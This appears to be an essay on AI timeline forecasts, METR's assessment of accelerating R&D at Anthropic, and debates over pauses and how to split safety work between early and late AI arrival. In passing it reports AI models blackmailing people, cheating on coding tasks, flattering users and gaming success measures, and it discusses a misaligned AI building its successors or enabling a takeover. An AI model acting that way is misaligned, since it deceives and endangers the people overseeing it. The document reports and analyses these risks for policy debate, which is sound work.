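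They got mid-2028 by extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, and late 2027 by extending the share of research tasks AI had automated. Their own model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the current speed-up. That date deserves little weight, because even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, and they had not worked out why the model was wrong. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the overall forecast somewhat too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

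### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason for the November revision was a study METR had published five days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

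METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

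The result depends a lot on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores are too low, some of the apparent acceleration is probably not real.

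METR's data also included models Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

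Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on Erdil's objections, and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR was still able to share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

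Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic states that it has met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

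### What a twofold speed-up implies

AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast. Working backward from METR's estimate, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the software speedup at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

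She then assumes, as in the example above, that labor and experimental compute matter about equally. Software progress that is two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. This similarity is weaker support for her estimate than it appears, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them and her estimate depends on how far labor can replace experiments.

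By the same square-root rule, the tenfold acceleration in Erdil's forecast would take about a hundredfold increase in effective labor, even before ideas became harder to find. METR's finding is therefore far from the event he gave a 10% chance. Anthropic's experience does not show that software alone could sustain the loop, because compute was also still growing. A one-time gain from AI assistance could double the pace for a while even if the loop then faded.

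But the finding conflicts with another of Erdil's expectations, from 2025, that economic and algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. Most US businesses still don't use AI, yet one leading developer appears to be improving its models twice as fast as before. The conflict would be smaller if the true speedup were near 1.3 times, or if the gains were confined to tasks with clear answers, which supply much of METR's evidence. Still, if AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, shortages of experiments and data have not yet kept additional research labor from speeding up progress.

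Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence in December that supports both sides. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth in model abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best available when released, with less than 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that software can advance quickly without ever-larger training runs, which weakens Erdil's objection about scale. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with relatively little compute after using far more on experiments, so small training runs do not show that compute for experiments is plentiful.

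Erdil has moved toward the AI 2027 view without adopting it. In 2025, he gave a tenfold acceleration a 10% chance over a decade, or about 1% a year. In November 2026, he told Patel that an even larger, twentyfold acceleration had a 10% to 20% chance over three years, or about 3% to 7% a year. He still thought the evidence did not justify high confidence in a software-only singularity. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate greatly afterward.

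## What longer timelines would change about safety work

Erdil's essay makes no recommendation about AI safety. He and Besiroglu gave their advice in the April 2025 interview with Patel, and they based most of it on their doubts about long-range planning and a software-only singularity rather than on any particular date.

### Adapting instead of planning

Erdil wanted better institutions in general, and enough flexibility to respond to new information. He doubted that anyone in 2025 could plan in detail for a period of explosive growth, because people would learn so much that the plan would be out of date by the time they needed it. Besiroglu advised concentrating on the near term, where people can predict the effects of their actions much better. He thought it hopeless to look for ways to reliably improve the very distant future, and compared this to trying to help today's people from the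 1500s.

Their example of failed planning was Britain's preparation for air raids before the Second World War. The government expected hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks. According to Erdil, bombing caused fewer casualties than that in Britain over the whole six years. Defenders shot down daytime bombers, night bombers mostly missed, and firefighters coped better than planners had expected. Patel objected that bombing did become enormously destructive, and that one night of firebombing in Tokyo killed 84,000 people. The planners' forecast was badly wrong for 1939 but closer to right by 1945, so if AI forecasters make the same kind of mistake, the danger they describe will still come, but later than they said.

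Patel cited the abolition of slavery as a case of people steering the future. British campaigners in the 1700s argued that slavery was wrong, and the British Empire later used its power to end it elsewhere. Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrialization had made it inefficient, and noted that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel countered with ancient Rome, where about one person in five was a slave. According to a historian he had interviewed, Rome's more developed economy had led to more slavery. If that is right, economic growth does not reliably end slavery, and campaigners may have helped to end it.

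Patel worried most that trillions of digital minds might one day suffer, perhaps because suffering workers turned out to be more productive. Erdil told him not to give up. He suggested aligning present AI systems to value happiness and dislike suffering, and building society's capacity to intervene if such a problem appeared. He admitted that he did not know how to build that capacity. Work on present systems, at least, can start before anyone knows when more powerful ones will arrive.

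### The case for speeding up

Mechanize's founders wanted to automate work as fast as possible and stood to profit if they succeeded. Erdil expected living standards to rise by more than they have since 1800. He thought wages would rise at first, as AI took over parts of people's jobs and made the rest more valuable. He expected wages to fall eventually, but by then people would own enormous amounts of capital, and even those who owned none would be much better off than today. Besiroglu estimated that automating work a year sooner would be worth perhaps tens of trillions of dollars in consumption.

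Erdil also guessed that each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or even 200 million, because cures would come later. He valued each life at $10 million, a high-end Western figure, so 100 million deaths came to $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times the world's annual output. His estimate of deaths is also high, since about 60 million people die each year and AI would not prevent every death as soon as it arrived.

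Erdil argued that people who oppose acceleration despite such numbers must care a great deal about the distant future and believe they can influence it. His own figures do not support this. A hundred million people is about 1.2% of those now alive. If a year's delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1.2 percentage points, it would save more people alive today than would die because of it, even without counting future generations. With 60 million deaths, the threshold is about 0.7 points. The founders' case therefore depends on their view that delay does little to reduce the risk, or that the risk is already small.

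### Whether AI will treat people well

The founders explained why they considered the risk small in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current training methods give AI alien goals and that a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing them. The founders objected that the two had almost no evidence for this. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and making antisemitic remarks, but the founders answered that these are rare and distinctly human kinds of bad behavior.

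They also rejected the book's analogy with evolution, because evolution shaped human desires only indirectly, through genes. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so they compared it to upbringing. For example, a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers get only one try, because safety methods tested on weak AI must work the first time on AI that could defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expected a long period between those two stages. They gave the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but cannot take over the world. People would find problems in AI systems with that much power while they could still fix them, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Milder forms of the risks they found most plausible already exist, such as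 models that flatter users or cheat on the measure of success.

But human-like motives are not very reassuring. In the April interview, Patel pointed out that the conquistador Hernán Cortés had human motives too. He also relayed Kokotajlo's argument that the Spanish conquered the Native Americans even though Cortés had to break off his conquest to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Rivalry between AI systems might protect people just as little. Fixing problems as they appear also works only if developers notice them, and developers would see no problem in a model that behaves well because it is still weak.

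Gradual correction also needs time. If AI made ten years of progress in six months, developers would have few chances to test one version before the next arrived. The founders' optimism about safety therefore depends partly on their doubts about a software-only singularity, which Erdil now considers more likely than he did in 2025.

### The dispute over a pause

The AI Futures Project gives nearly the opposite advice. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantial slowdown. They think companies are not on track to align such an AI, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

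Under the plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), companies would first stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they were serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

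Lifland was responding to Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei proposed instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout the acceleration. These estimates come from a model that did not predict the present speed of progress, but they would have to be very wrong to change Lifland's conclusion, since he thinks safety requires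 many years of slowdown.

Other safety researchers want narrower measures. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while companies were still building it, and that they could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

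A single company could also pause first. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had argued against such unilateral pauses, but *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defended a conditional version in which the company would move its staff to alignment and product work, then resume training if its rivals did not follow. Irving acknowledged that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence.

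A pause might also last too long. The researcher Katja Grace considers this a minor danger, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little, and that people would not forget about a technology as valuable as AI. By Erdil's count of lives, each unnecessary year of a pause would itself be a catastrophe. His figure and Grace's view can both be right only if the risk from AI is well above one or two percent.

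Erdil told Patel in November 2026 that he still thought it was too early to pause. In April 2025 he had objected to a pause because alignment research needs ever-larger models to study. He said that someone who had spent years on alignment with the computing power of 2016 would have discovered none of the things that later proved useful, and that a pause in 2025 would leave researchers just as stuck. This argument depends heavily on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is 15 years away, today's models may resemble it as little as the models of 2016 resemble today's. If it is one year away, researchers already have something very close to the system they need to understand, but too little time to study it.

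Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both think society must take AI's potential to transform the world seriously and needs a sensible plan. Both want the US to stop antagonizing China if a safe transition to superintelligence will require a global treaty. Erdil's emphasis has changed since 2025, when he mostly warned against plans. The AI Futures Project would find it hard to have good relations with China while pursuing its fallback plan, which includes efforts to slow China down.

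### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Most safety researchers cannot order a pause, but they can choose what to work on. The answer depends on how likely each timeline is and on the leverage of the work, meaning how much a given amount of it improves the outcome if that timeline turns out to be true. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, work that pays off only in that case is the better choice when

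*p* × (leverage of early work) > (1 − *p*) × (leverage of late work).

At *p* = 20%, early work is the better choice only if it has more than four times the leverage of late work. At 50%, it only has to have more leverage than late work. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds close to these for an intelligence explosion before 2029, so their disagreement can change which work is best.

Longer timelines should not move everyone from one kind of work to the other, because people do the best projects first and later ones achieve less. Suppose each doubling of effort on either kind of work brings the same additional benefit. The best share of effort for early work is then as follows.

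| Leverage of early work compared with late work | Early arrival 20% likely | Early arrival 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% | 67% |
| Four times as high | 50% | 80% |

Moving from Erdil's odds to Kokotajlo's would shift about a third of the whole field's safety effort. A single researcher may still do best to specialize.

Early work includes protecting current models from theft, monitoring them for dangerous behavior and planning how to reduce risk with existing techniques. Late work includes basic research, training new researchers and building institutions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds outreach to high-school and college students, and support for junior politicians who may later hold senior office. It also recommends developing a community of safety researchers in China, which is more likely to lead in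 AI if the technology arrives late.

Some slow projects cannot wait, although people sometimes argue that everyone should prepare for early arrival first and turn to slower projects if it does not happen. A student who enters the field in 2027 might lead a research group by 2040, but one who starts much later will not have ten years of experience by then. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which does much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and six to 56 times as large by 2045. Early preparation also has some lasting value, since researchers who prepare for 2027 can move to other problems if AI arrives later.

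In what it calls a rough note, Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Someone trying to prevent an AI takeover can achieve more if AI arrives early, because the risk is higher and fewer other people have had time to work on the problem. But Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It values a 2045 arrival less than either, a ranking that depends largely on its expectation that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will have more influence by then.

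Based on these estimates, Forethought recommends that different people plan for different timelines. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most to prevent a takeover if AI arrives within a few years. Donors may do more if it takes closer to ten years, because new organizations need time to grow before they can spend large sums well. Work on other problems, such as preventing coups or keeping public debate healthy, probably helps most if AI is more than ten years away, since society is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

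The advice to researchers does not account for how likely each date is. If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, a researcher would have to reduce takeover risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case for it to be the better focus. If the 2027 case had only a 20% chance, the requirement would rise to 5.2 to 6 times as much. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers meet the lower requirement, but many of them would not meet the higher one.

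### Beliefs that matter besides the date

Opinions about how AI will treat people can matter more than timelines. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the explosion is 20% likely, the total risk is 10%, and if it is 50% likely, the total risk is 25%. By Erdil's count, a one-year pause would have to remove about an eighth of the first risk, or a twentieth of the second, to save more living people than would die because of the delay. Now suppose the explosion has only a 2% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is then 0.4% or 1%, and in both cases a one-year pause would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. Patel identified how AI will treat people as an important disagreement between the two men, who differed over how much can be inferred about much more powerful models from the good behavior of current ones.

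Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less about planning than their advice suggests. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail under close examination. His remedy is to write them out in detail and look for the failures. *AI 2040*, his group's newer scenario, presents its policy recommendations this way and deliberately assumes that the government follows them. Longer timelines weaken the case for this exercise, because more will change before anyone uses the plan. There is still a case for it, because a detailed scenario can also reveal which institutions a country lacks, and those take years to build.

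The two sides also disagree about who will control AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their few best models, about ten minds could decide almost everything. Besiroglu expected many companies to bring about the change, with economic forces mattering more than any one laboratory's preferences. Barnett said on his podcast with Erdil that AI would mostly do ordinary work throughout the economy, which fits Besiroglu's view. Safety work should concentrate on security and oversight at a handful of companies if Kokotajlo is right, but general laws and institutions matter more if Besiroglu is right, because no single company would offer that much leverage.

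Concentration is more likely if AI arrives early, because Forethought expects rapid software gains to drive an early arrival, while chip production would matter more in a later one. Concentration is still possible on a longer timeline, since AI could spread through the whole economy by 2045 but come from only two or three suppliers.
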